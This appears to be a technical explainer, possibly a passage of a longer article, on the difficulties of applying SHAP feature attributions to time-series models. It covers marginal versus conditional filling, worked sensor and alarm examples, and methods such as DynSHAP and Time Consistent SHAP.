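# Why SHAP is hard to apply to time series

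## What SHAP computes and which of its assumptions suit tables

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a positive or negative number. These numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output, usually the model's average prediction. They are calculated with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko first suggested using the rule to explain predictions in 2010, according to *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package for such explanations. The idea became popular after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the method its name and a practical algorithm.

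Suppose a bank's model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 30 percent, compared with an average of 10 percent. SHAP might attribute 15 of the 20 extra percentage points to the applicant's existing debts, 8 to a low income and minus 3 to a long time with the same employer. Such inputs form a table with one row per applicant and one column per input.

A time series, by contrast, is a grid of channels by time steps, where each channel is one measured variable and the order of the steps matters. A weather station that records 14 quantities every hour produces 336 numbers in a day, and *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasting models that take an input of this size. Each number in the grid is a cell, which holds the value of one channel at one time step. A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has several.

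*Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists classification, forecasting, regression and generation among the common tasks for models that use such grids. Classification assigns the whole series to a category, such as a type of physical activity based on a phone's motion sensors. Forecasting predicts the next values, such as tomorrow's 24 hourly temperatures from today's readings. Another task, sequence scoring, rates the newest event in light of earlier events. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) studies a model of this kind, which scores a customer's banking history for signs that a fraudster has taken over the account.

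SHAP explains one number at a time. For a classifier, that number is usually the probability of one category. A 24-hour forecast contains 24 numbers, and each has its own explanation. In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) use models to estimate a patient's chance of survival at several future dates, and likewise compute separate attributions for each date.

### Sharing a payoff

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives a payoff v(S) for every coalition S. A coalition is any group of players, including the empty group and the full one. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. If player i joins S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the player's marginal contribution to that coalition.

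The difficulty in sharing the profit fairly is that a player's marginal contribution depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is an average. With M players, and with s standing for the number of players in S, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out player i. The fraction has a simple meaning. If the players join one at a time in a random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The randomness is of a particular kind, though. Every coalition size from 0 to M − 1 is equally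 likely, and within a size every coalition is equally likely. With three players, for example, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two coalitions of one other player have weight 1/6 each, and the coalition of both other players has weight 1/3.

In an example game with two players, A and B, the output is 10 with neither player, 14 with A alone, 12 with B alone and 20 with both. A adds 4 if it joins first and 20 − 12 = 8 if it joins second, so its average contribution is 6. B adds 2 if it joins first and 20 − 14 = 6 if it joins second, so its average is 4. The two averages sum to 10, the full increase in output from 10 to 20. Of that increase, A alone adds 4 and B alone adds 2. The other 4 arises only when both are present, and the formula splits it evenly between them.

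Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, list four properties of this rule, and no other rule has all of them:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full coalition minus the payoff of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every coalition receive the same value.
- Dummy player: a player who never changes the payoff receives zero.
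- Linearity: if someone adds two games together, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same rule from three properties stated for models. Local accuracy, which corresponds to efficiency, requires the attributions plus the reference output to equal the prediction. Missingness requires zero attribution for an input that is already absent from the case being explained. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input's marginal contribution stays the same or increases in every coalition, the input's attribution does not fall.

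These guarantees concern how a game's payoffs are divided, whatever the payoffs are. Shapley values satisfy efficiency and symmetry even when the payoffs v(S) make little sense. Most of the problems with time series come from v itself rather than from how the payoffs are divided.

Lundberg and Lee also checked the rule against human judgment. In one test, a sickness score was 5 when a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient had both, and 0 with neither. When a patient has both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1, and the same holds for the cough. In a second test, three men's joint earnings depended on the best score among them. People recruited online gave explanations that agreed much better with SHAP than with competing methods. But a person can think through every case with two or three players,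 so the tests are weak evidence that anyone would find the same rule natural for 336 cells.

### Turning a model into a game

A prediction model does not define payoffs for partial groups of inputs. For example, a model that takes debts, income and length of employment usually returns an error when it receives income alone. To apply Shapley's rule, the user has to decide what the players are and what it means for one to be absent.

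A player is any unit of input that receives one attribution. In a table, it is normally a column. A coalition is a set of players that keep their real values from the case being explained, while all other players count as absent. The value function turns a coalition into a model output and includes a method for handling the absent players. One method is to train a new model for every subset of the inputs. An older technique for linear models does this, but 20 inputs would require about a million models. SHAP instead keeps the one trained model and replaces the absent players' values with values from other data, called the background, which is often a sample of the training set.

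There are two main ways to fill. Marginal filling takes the absent players' values from the background without regard to the values that the coalition keeps. Conditional filling uses values that are plausible given the kept ones. If f is the model, x the input under explanation and X a random draw from the data, then

- marginal filling: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ];
- conditional filling: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ].

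Here x_S stands for the kept values, X_rest for the substitutes, and E for an average over the draws. The formulas differ only in the condition after the bar.

Suppose a thermometer reads 12, 13, 14 and 15 degrees in four successive hours, and a coalition keeps the first and third readings. The background contains a winter day with readings of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Marginal filling with that day produces 12, 1, 14, −1, a series that jumps by more than ten degrees every hour. Conditional filling would choose the second and fourth values from those that occur alongside 12 and 14, perhaps 13 and 15. The marginal substitutes don't fit the readings that the coalition kept, but they fit each other because they come from the same day. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes marginal filling a milder assumption than drawing every absent value separately.

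Marginal filling is often called "interventional", the term used in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), because it amounts to intervening on the model's input by changing some of the numbers. Conditional filling is also called "observational". When the background is a single fixed input, the results are called baseline Shapley values.

Anokhina and colleagues present marginal and conditional filling as answers to different questions, so marginal filling is not simply a shortcut to conditional filling. Marginal filling asks what the model would output if someone overwrote part of its input, whether or not the result could occur, while conditional filling asks what it would output for a realistic case that shares the known values. Because conditional filling keeps cases realistic, it can give credit to an input the model never uses if that input is correlated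 with one the model does use. It also requires an estimate, for every coalition, of how all the inputs depend on one another, which is hard to obtain.

### Kernel SHAP step by step

The formula for φᵢ requires the value of every coalition, and M inputs form 2ᴹ coalitions. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about ten inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. It works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs.

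1. Draw a set of coalitions at random. Write each one as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every player that is present. Add the empty and the full coalition.
2. Fill in the absent players. For each coalition, take the rows of the background one by one and overwrite them with the real values of the players that are present. Every background row yields one hybrid input.
3. Call the model on each hybrid and average the outputs over the background rows. That average is v(S). Every evaluation of the model on one filled-in input is a model call, and these calls usually take up most of the running time.
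4. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from the ones and zeros. The coefficient of each player is its attribution.

An ordinary regression would not return Shapley values in step 4. It does so only if coalitions count according to their size, with the weight

k(M, s) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ),

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions with s players. This is the "kernel" in the name of the method. For four players the weights come out as follows.

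| Players present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total for this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Small and large coalitions get the most weight. A coalition of one player shows what that player does alone, and a coalition that lacks one player shows what the missing player adds to all the others. A half-full coalition mixes the effects of many players. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight because the denominator is zero, so in practice the regression has to match their values exactly. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write this as two constraints. The intercept must equal v of the empty coalition, and the coefficients must sum to the difference in v between the full and empty coalitions. Efficiency therefore holds in every run, even when the individual attributions are inaccurate.

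In the two-player game, the regression's intercept must be 10, and its two coefficients must add up to 10. The remaining coalitions, A alone with an output of 14 and B alone with 12, have equal weight. Coefficients of 4 and 2 would fit these two outputs exactly, but they add up to only 6. To reach 10 with the smallest squared error, the regression adds 2 to each, which gives 6 and 4 again.

Implementations differ in where they apply the weights. Aas and colleagues draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights, then treat all the draws equally in the regression. With four players, a bit more than a quarter of the draws would have two players present. Anokhina and colleagues draw every coalition with the same probability and put the weights into the regression. Both procedures estimate the same attributions, but a program that combined them would count the weights twice.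 The matrix that converts coalition values into attributions depends only on which coalitions were drawn, so it can be reused from one prediction to the next.

Because the sample is random, the attributions are estimates and can differ between runs. Covert and Lee showed that they converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows. Those values depend on the user's choice of players, background data and method of filling in absent features, so a larger sample does not correct a badly chosen value function.

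### From a conditional average to a single fill

Step 2 of the algorithm uses marginal filling, although the definition of SHAP does not. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, v(S), which is the model's average output given the known values. They then simplify this expectation in two stages, each based on an assumption they describe as optional.

The first assumption is that the inputs are independent. If income carries no information about debts, the distribution of debts given income is the same as the overall distribution of debts, so conditional filling is the same as marginal filling. A sample of background rows is then enough, and there is no need to estimate how the inputs depend on one another.

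The second assumption is that the model is linear. For a linear model, the average of the outputs equals the output for the average input, so one hybrid with every absent player set to its mean can replace the whole background. This divides the number of model calls by the number of background rows. The shortcut can fail badly for other models. For example, if a model squares its only input, and that input is −1 in half the background rows and 1 in the other half, the average output is 1 but the output for the average input is 0.

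When both assumptions hold, the attributions can be calculated exactly without sampling. Input j receives βⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), which is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. An input at its mean therefore receives an attribution of zero, even if its coefficient is large.

Kernel SHAP, as most people run it, makes the first assumption and leaves the second to the user, who may supply many background rows or just one. Jullum and colleagues stress that the 2017 definition is conditional, while the estimate that goes with it is marginal. They reviewed the available software and found that almost all packages compute only marginal values. The widely used SHAP library for Python does list a component that its developers describe as filling in missing features from the observed ones, but its Kernel SHAP documentation describes simply replacing missing features with background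 values. A user who runs the default settings therefore gets marginal values rather than the conditional ones in the definition, and the two agree only to the extent that the inputs are independent.

### What makes a table the easy case

SHAP's theory covers more than tabular data, although people often describe SHAP as a tabular method. Lundberg and Lee state their results for "simplified inputs", which are strings of ones and zeros, together with a mapping that turns each string into something the model can process. The theorems apply whether a one stands for a column, a word in a sentence or a patch of an image.

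"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also tests SHAP on images. It applies Kernel SHAP to a network that recognises handwritten digits, using 50,000 samples per explanation. It then masks 20 percent of the pixels in images of an 8, choosing those whose removal should turn the prediction into a 3. Over 20 random images, masking based on better approximations of the SHAP values moved the prediction further towards the 3. The test was small, and 50,000 samples is about fourteen times the current library's default for a 784-pixel image. Still, neighbouring pixels depend on each other much as neighbouring time steps do, so SHAP can formally be applied to inputs that are ordered or correlated.

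Bento and colleagues write that Kernel SHAP is unsuitable for sequences because it attributes a prediction only to the features of the latest event and ignores the history the model has stored. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, similarly object that it works with a static set of features and ignores continuity over time. Both criticisms fairly describe the usual set-up, but Bento and colleagues' remedy keeps the kernel weights and the regression. It changes only the players, by replacing the mapping from ones and zeros to inputs so that a zero can blank out a whole past event.

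The claim is right only about practice. SHAP's *Index* of components includes tools for hiding parts of texts and images, but none specifically for time series. The version of Kernel SHAP in cuML, a library from the RAPIDS project for machine learning on graphics processors, currently accepts only tabular data. Still, as *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) notes, SHAP applies directly to a series if each point is treated as a feature. A user can flatten a grid of 14 channels by 24 steps into a row with 336 columns, and the software will return 336 numbers. Whether those numbers mean anything depends on four conditions that tables tend to meet.

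In a table, each column is a natural player. The Kernel SHAP function in the SHAP library takes a matrix of samples by features and returns attributions in the same layout. This works well when a column such as "income" means the same thing in every row and the reader wants one number for it. In a time series, a player could be a cell, a time step, a channel over its whole history or a run of neighbouring steps, and each choice defines a different game.

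Tables also tend to have few players, which suits the defaults in SHAP software. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features. Since version 0.47.0, the Python library's default has been to keep only the ten most important features in the final regression, which changes nothing for a table with ten columns. This default is also safe for some wider tables, if most of their columns are irrelevant. In one of the 2017 tests, a regression that discards most inputs did well on a decision tree that used only 3 of its 100 inputs. For a series with one player per cell, however, the same default would leave at least 326 of the weather station's 336 cells without any attribution. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, as Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting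 SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*.

Background rows in a table are interchangeable. Each describes a separate applicant, their order carries no information, and any applicant's income is a possible value for the income column. The SHAP library's standard tool for hiding tabular features can therefore use a random subset of the background rows, by default at most 100. Stretches cut from a time series are not interchangeable, because the tenth value may fall at noon in one and at midnight in another, or one may come from before a lasting change in level and the other from after it.

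The last condition is weak dependence between the columns, which tables meet only roughly. Aas and colleagues note that truly independent inputs are very rare in observational data, and warn that explanations can be badly wrong when the dependence is strong, even for a linear model. For example, marginal filling can give a 20-year-old applicant 30 years with the same employer. In many tables, only a few pairs of columns clash like this, and a user can spot them from the correlations. In a time series, such clashes are normal because almost every value depends closely on its neighbours. A coalition that keeps some steps and replaces others can easily produce the kind of unrealistic patient trajectory that Anokhina and colleagues set out to avoid.

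## A forecaster with two correlated inputs

Marginal and conditional filling can disagree even when a model has only two inputs. Suppose a sensor takes hourly readings that each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and successive readings have a correlation of 0.9. A forecasting model receives two successive readings and returns the newer one as its prediction for the next hour. If both readings are 1, the model predicts 1. Its average prediction is 0, so SHAP divides a difference of 1 between the two readings.

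Two players form only four coalitions, so the Shapley values are easy to work out by hand. The value of each coalition is as follows.

| Readings kept | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Older only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Newer only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when the coalition contains just the older reading. Marginal filling takes the newer reading from unrelated days, so the output averages 0. Conditional filling takes it from days when the older reading was also 1, and the newer reading averages 0.9 on those days.

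With marginal filling, the older reading adds nothing whether it comes first or second, so its attribution is 0 and the newer reading's is 1. With conditional filling, the older reading adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its attribution is the average, 0.45, even though the model doesn't use it. The newer reading adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.55.

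Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for linear models with two inputs of this kind. Under conditional filling, an input the model ignores receives half the product of the correlation, the other input's coefficient and the ignored input's own value. If the older reading had been −1 and the newer one still 1, the attributions would have been −0.45 and 1.45. Rozenfeld points out that giving an ignored input a nonzero attribution does not break the dummy-player property, because that property concerns payoffs in the game. The older reading does change the payoff in the conditional game, since it carries information about the newer one.

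### Explaining the model or explaining the data

The causal argument for marginal filling comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They separate quantities in the world from the numbers fed into a program. A high reading usually follows a high reading in the world, but overwriting the older number in the program's input doesn't change the newer one. The inputs cause the program's output, so one should measure an input's effect by setting that input and letting the others vary as they usually do, which is what marginal filling does. On this view, the SHAP software was right and the conditional definition in Lundberg and Lee (2017) was wrong.

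Rozenfeld shows that conditional attributions for two inputs are the average of the attributions under each causal direction. If the older reading drives the newer one, the older gets 0.9 and the newer 0.1. If the newer drives the older, the older gets 0 and the newer 1. The averages are 0.45 and 0.55. In a table of loan applicants, nobody may know which way the influence runs, so averaging the two is at least a neutral guess. In a time series, half of the average comes from assuming that a later hour influences an earlier one, so the objection is stronger for series than for tables.

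There is also a good argument for conditional filling. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) points out that marginal attributions can differ between two models that make the same predictions on all real data. If the two sensor readings were always equal, a model that returned the older one would make the same forecasts as a model that returned the newer one. Marginal filling would still give all the credit to the older reading in the first model and to the newer reading in the second.

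This makes it possible to hide what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it by penalizing any direct dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of the data. Its marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions of the two networks stayed similar. Only the conditional attributions showed what someone checking for discrimination would want to know, that the adjusted network could still infer sex from the other inputs.

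Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested one example for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten inputs with their average values, in order of attribution, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because they measured risk in log-odds, where a logistic regression is linear and an input's marginal attribution is exactly the change from setting that input to its mean. However, an applicant would also want to know about that change.

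In their other example, they took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, so marginal filling gives the others zero attribution, even when one of them is the true cause.

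The same distinction applies to the sensor. An engineer needs the attributions 0 and 1 to tell whether a fault in the older reading would spoil the forecast, while 0.45 and 0.55 are more useful to a scientist who wants to know which hours carry information about the forecast.

An analyst can report both. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, split each conditional attribution into a direct part and a part that arises through other inputs. For the sensor, the newer reading's 0.55 is entirely direct, and the older reading's 0.45 arises entirely through the newer one, which shows that the model ignores the older reading. The direct parts add up to 0.55, so they differ from the marginal attributions, which add up to 1. At a minimum, anyone who publishes Shapley attributions should state which value function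 they used, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends.

### An alarm that almost never fires

Marginal filling does not distort the explanation of the model itself in this example, because the forecaster returns the newer reading whatever the older one is. An implausible pair of readings therefore produces the same output as a plausible pair with the same newer reading. Marginal filling can distort the explanation when a model's output depends on the relationship between its inputs.

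Suppose a monitoring rule returns 1 (an alarm) if two successive readings differ by more than 1.5, and 0 otherwise. The difference between two real readings has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. A gap of 1.5 is more than three times that, so the alarm fires on about 0.08 percent of real pairs. If the two readings come from unrelated days, the variance of the difference is 2, so the alarm fires on about 29 percent of pairs.

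Marginal filling creates such unrelated pairs whenever it keeps one reading and replaces the other. In an ordinary case, the older reading is 1.5, the newer one is 1 and the alarm does not go off. The coalition values are now the probabilities of an alarm.

| Readings kept | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Older only (1.5) | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| Newer only (1) | 0.315 | 0.001 |
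| Both | 0 | 0 |

From the marginal column, the older reading gets an attribution of 0.093 and the newer one −0.094. A user would conclude that the older reading raised the risk of an alarm by nine percentage points and the newer one lowered it by about the same amount. In the real data, a reading of 1.5 is followed by an alarm about once in a thousand times. The attributions come almost entirely from pairs of readings that hardly ever occur. With conditional filling, both attributions are smaller than 0.001.

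Checking efficiency does not reveal the two errors, because they cancel in the sum of the attributions. If both readings had been 1, even the separate attributions would have looked right, because false alarms would have been equally common on both sides.

The value of 0.0008 in the first row depends on taking both absent readings from the same day. If each came from a different day, the alarm would fire on 29 percent of pairs when the coalition keeps neither reading. Two readings of 1 would then get −0.14 each, as if together they had prevented a likely alarm. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated such separate draws the clearest of the variants they saw, so a method can seem clear to its users and still rely on unrealistic inputs.

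Frye and colleagues measured how often this kind of error misleads. They generated data with 20 inputs that normally agree, apart from some noise. In 1 percent of cases, the first five inputs disagreed with the other 15. A standard outlier detector found these cases with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation had to give the five largest attributions to the first five inputs. Marginal filling failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The spliced inputs were themselves outliers, so the detector responded to deviations that the filling had created. Conditional filling made far fewer errors, but it drew from the true distribution, which a user would not know.

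Rozenfeld regards such failures as practical problems, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly. That explanation fits a neural network, whose output on pairs unlike its training data may be arbitrary, but not the alarm, which follows its rule exactly on every pair. The alarm's marginal attributions correctly describe the rule's behaviour, but mostly on pairs that the user will never see. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the marginal approach but evaluates the model only on plausible inputs. That would remove most of the false alarms if the user can identify which inputs are plausible.

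### What conditional filling needs from the data

Aas and colleagues kept Kernel SHAP's weights and regression but replaced its marginal filling with one of four estimators of how the absent values depend on the kept ones:

- The Gaussian estimator treats all inputs as jointly normal, so that standard formulas give the distribution of the absent values.
- The copula estimator keeps each input's own observed distribution and uses the normal formulas only for the dependence between inputs.
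- The empirical estimator gives more weight to training rows whose values for the kept inputs resemble those of the case under explanation.
- The combined estimator uses the empirical approach when the coalition keeps at most three inputs and one of the other two approaches otherwise.

They tested these on simulated data with three and ten inputs, where they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. For a linear model with three normally distributed inputs, ordinary Kernel SHAP did well when the inputs were independent, but all the alternatives were more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed inputs and a model that changes in steps, Kernel SHAP's average error was 1.182. The Gaussian estimator reduced this to 0.377, the empirical one to 0.307 and a combination of the two to 0.199. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, had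 almost the same error as Kernel SHAP, at 1.181.

These improvements are large, but they are measured against the conditional answer. By the same standard, the marginal attributions of 0 and 1 for the sensor are each wrong by 0.45, even though they describe the forecaster correctly. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) avoids this by treating marginal and conditional filling as two different games and comparing each method with the exact answer to its own game. In its tests on five synthetic datasets of movement-like series, learned conditional filling improved explanations only when the model used for filling was accurate.

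Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from bank records. Its inputs were 28 summary figures, such as the mean and maximum, calculated from six daily series over a year, such as account balances. They explained the predictions in terms of these figures, not the series themselves. For one customer, a group of related inputs raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the combined estimator, but lowered it the most according to ordinary Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the true values for real customers, but a bank that had to justify its decision would give opposite reasons depending on the method.

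The summaries also kept the number of inputs manageable. The weather station from the previous section records 336 values a day. A Gaussian estimator for that grid needs 336 means and 56,616 variances and covariances, but a year of records has only 365 separate days to estimate them from. The empirical estimator does worse. Aas and colleagues found that it worked very well when the coalition kept only a few inputs, but did worse than the Gaussian and copula estimators when it kept more. A coalition with half of the station's cells keeps 168 values, and no past day is likely to match today on all of them. The dependence can also change over time, so an estimate from winter data may not suit a summer day.

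Computation is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues show that even for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the work needed to compute exact conditional values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Most of this work is the same for every prediction and can be done just once, but even that is too much for 336 cells. The estimates also lack a reliable measure of uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shapr, the package by Jullum and colleagues, offers many conditional estimators but no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

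A forecasting model offers a possible shortcut, since it already predicts values from earlier ones. In *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) fill in a missing value with the model's one-step forecast. They simulated a series in which each value depends directly on the values one and three steps back, but not on the value two steps back. When they replaced one past value at a time, the measured importance of the value two steps back stayed close to zero, as it should. The Shapley version also ranked the values one and three steps back highest, for both a classical model and a neural network. These scores describe a model's accuracy over a whole test period rather than a single prediction, and a bad forecaster will produce bad substitutes.

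### DynSHAP: conditional filling for medical records

DynSHAP, which Anokhina and colleagues published in September 2026, applies conditional filling to patients' medical histories. Patients visit at irregular times, so DynSHAP first divides time into equal bins and averages the measurements in each bin. Each cell (one variable in one bin) is a player. Two versions of the method use marginal filling, and a third, Temporal DynSHAP, uses conditional filling.

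1. For every variable in every bin after the first, fit a linear regression that predicts it from all the variables in the preceding bin.
2. For a given coalition, keep the patient's real values in the cells that are present.
3. Fill in absent cells in the first bin from the background. Fill in later ones with the regression's prediction plus normally distributed noise.
4. Call the model on several such fills and average the outputs.

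This needs far less data than estimating how all the cells depend on one another, because each regression covers only two neighbouring bins. However, information passes only from earlier bins to later ones. If a coalition keeps a patient's third visit and leaves out the second, the values filled in for the second visit don't depend on the third. In the sensor example, Temporal DynSHAP would draw a plausible newer reading to follow the older one. But when the coalition keeps only the newer reading, it would draw the older one from the background, as marginal filling does, and the false alarms would return.

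Anokhina and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated patients and two neural networks that predict survival, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit. The table shows the typical distance (root mean squared error) from the true conditional attributions.

| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Kernel DynSHAP (marginal) | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random numbers | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

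Conditional filling halved the error for DySurv and doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did slightly worse than random numbers by this measure. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear relationships in the data, but they did not test this. They computed the true values with the same forward procedure, using the real distributions instead of the fitted regressions. The comparison therefore measures how well the regressions match the data, and would not reveal any harm from ignoring later visits.

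A simpler check used independent data and a linear model, where marginal and conditional attributions should agree. The marginal versions matched the exact answer almost perfectly, but Temporal DynSHAP had an error of about 0.05, probably because its regressions fit chance patterns in the data. It was also less stable than Kernel DynSHAP on two of three datasets when the researchers added small amounts of noise to the inputs.

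The real data came from 312 patients in a liver disease trial and 500 records simulated from those of real patients, some of whom developed multiple sclerosis. Anokhina and colleagues used a deletion test, which replaces inputs in order of attributed importance and measures how much the prediction changes. On the liver data, the marginal version did slightly better for DySurv, and the two versions tied for Dynamic-DeepHit. On the multiple sclerosis data, a random order did at least as well as either version for DySurv. The researchers acknowledge that the test favours marginal filling because it replaces inputs with background values.

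The two versions also assigned credit to different times. For Dynamic-DeepHit on the liver data, marginal filling placed nearly all the credit in the last time bin, while Temporal DynSHAP, which uses conditional filling, gave more to earlier ones. Conditional filling can cause this shift even when a model ignores history. The sensor forecaster doesn't use history at all, yet conditional filling raised the older reading's credit from 0 to 0.45. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the conditional attributions alone whether the model used an early test result or whether that result merely predicted a later one.

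### The argument that Kernel SHAP carries over

Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, argue that Kernel SHAP suits time series. Its last step fits a linear regression, which doesn't account for time. They replace the regression with a vector autoregressive model, which predicts several channels from their past values. Like linear regression, this model uses ordinary least squares, so Lundberg and Lee's proof that the coefficients approach the Shapley values still applies. This shows that the regression step works for time series, but not that the filled-in series are realistic.

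Villani and colleagues also derive exact formulas for several classical models. The simplest is the autoregressive or AR model, which predicts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last W values. The attribution of the value w steps back has the same form as for the linear models in the previous section:

φ(t − w) = β(t − w) · ( y(t − w) − y*(t − w) ),

where β is the value's weight and the substitute y* takes the place of the mean. The proof is short. Adding a value to any coalition changes the output by its weight times the difference between the real value and the substitute. This change is the same for every coalition, so the average over coalitions is the same number. The sensor forecaster is an AR model with weights of 0 and 1. With a substitute of 0, the formula gives 0 and 1, the marginal answer.

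Similar formulas follow for moving-average (MA) models, which predict from past random shocks, and for VARMAX models, which combine several channels, past shocks and outside inputs. These formulas are less well justified because Villani and colleagues replace each shock with the difference between two successive values to express it in terms of observed values. A shock is normally the error of the previous forecast, which equals that difference only if the forecast repeated the last value.

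For AR models the result is exact and needs no sampling, even for a very long series. But it requires the substitute y* to be the same for every coalition and the model to be a weighted sum of its inputs. The first condition rules out conditional filling, where the substitute depends on the kept values. The second rules out the alarm, because the effect of one reading depends on the other. It also rules out neural networks, decision trees and any other models in which inputs interact, which are the models people most often need SHAP to explain.

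Villani and colleagues propose Time Consistent SHAP for such models. It uses ideas from the theory of games that unfold over time, in which partners receive payments on a schedule that gives none of them a reason to leave early. The players are whole channels rather than cells. The method has three steps.

1. Calculate each channel's Shapley value when the channel's entire history is either present or absent. This is the total to distribute over time.
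2. Fix the first time step at its real values for all channels and repeat the calculation for the remaining steps. Then fix the first two steps, the first three and so on.
3. Credit each time step with the drop in the channel's Shapley value that results from fixing that step.

With N channels and W steps, this involves W × 2ᴺ coalitions instead of 2ᵂᴺ. For the weather station, that is 393,216 instead of a 102-digit number.

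The method also reduces the number of breaks in a series. With a single channel, every input it creates consists of real values followed by substitutes, so there is at most one jump. Villani and colleagues think this may overcome the problem of correlation over time, but say that it needs further analysis. The sensor example suggests that the problem remains. With 0 as the substitute, the forecaster's readings still get attributions of 0 and 1. For the alarm, suppose the older reading is 1.6 and the newer one is 1. Keeping the older reading and replacing the newer one creates the pair 1.6 and 0, which sets off the alarm. The older reading therefore gets an attribution of 1 and the newer one −1, although the real readings were only 0.6 apart and did not set off the alarm.

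Villani and colleagues compared Time Consistent SHAP with their version of Kernel SHAP on a neural network that predicts household electricity use from the last ten time steps. They replaced absent values with zeros in both methods and used 1,000 samples for each. Time Consistent SHAP produced larger values and sharper spikes than Kernel SHAP, especially for earlier time steps, and the two methods generally gave their largest attributions to different predictions. The correct attributions for this network are unknown, so the experiment cannot show which method was more accurate.

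## What it means to remove part of a series

In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) tested whether classifiers treat zeros as missing information. They trained ROCKET, a popular time-series classifier, on 49 benchmark datasets with two classes each, then gave each model a series containing only zeros. A model with no information to distinguish the classes should give them similar probabilities. In 42 of the 49 cases, the model gave one class a probability above 95 percent.

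Class imbalance would explain the result only if, in most of the 49 datasets, about 96 percent of the series belonged to one class. A model should then give that class 96 percent even when a series carries no information. ROCKET's design suggests another explanation. It slides thousands of short random patterns along a series and records, among other things, the share of positions where each pattern's match exceeds a threshold. In a real series the match varies from place to place, so the share usually lies between 0 and 1. In a flat series the match is the same everywhere, so every share is exactly 0 or 1, which makes a flat line an extreme pattern for ROCKET rather than a neutral input.

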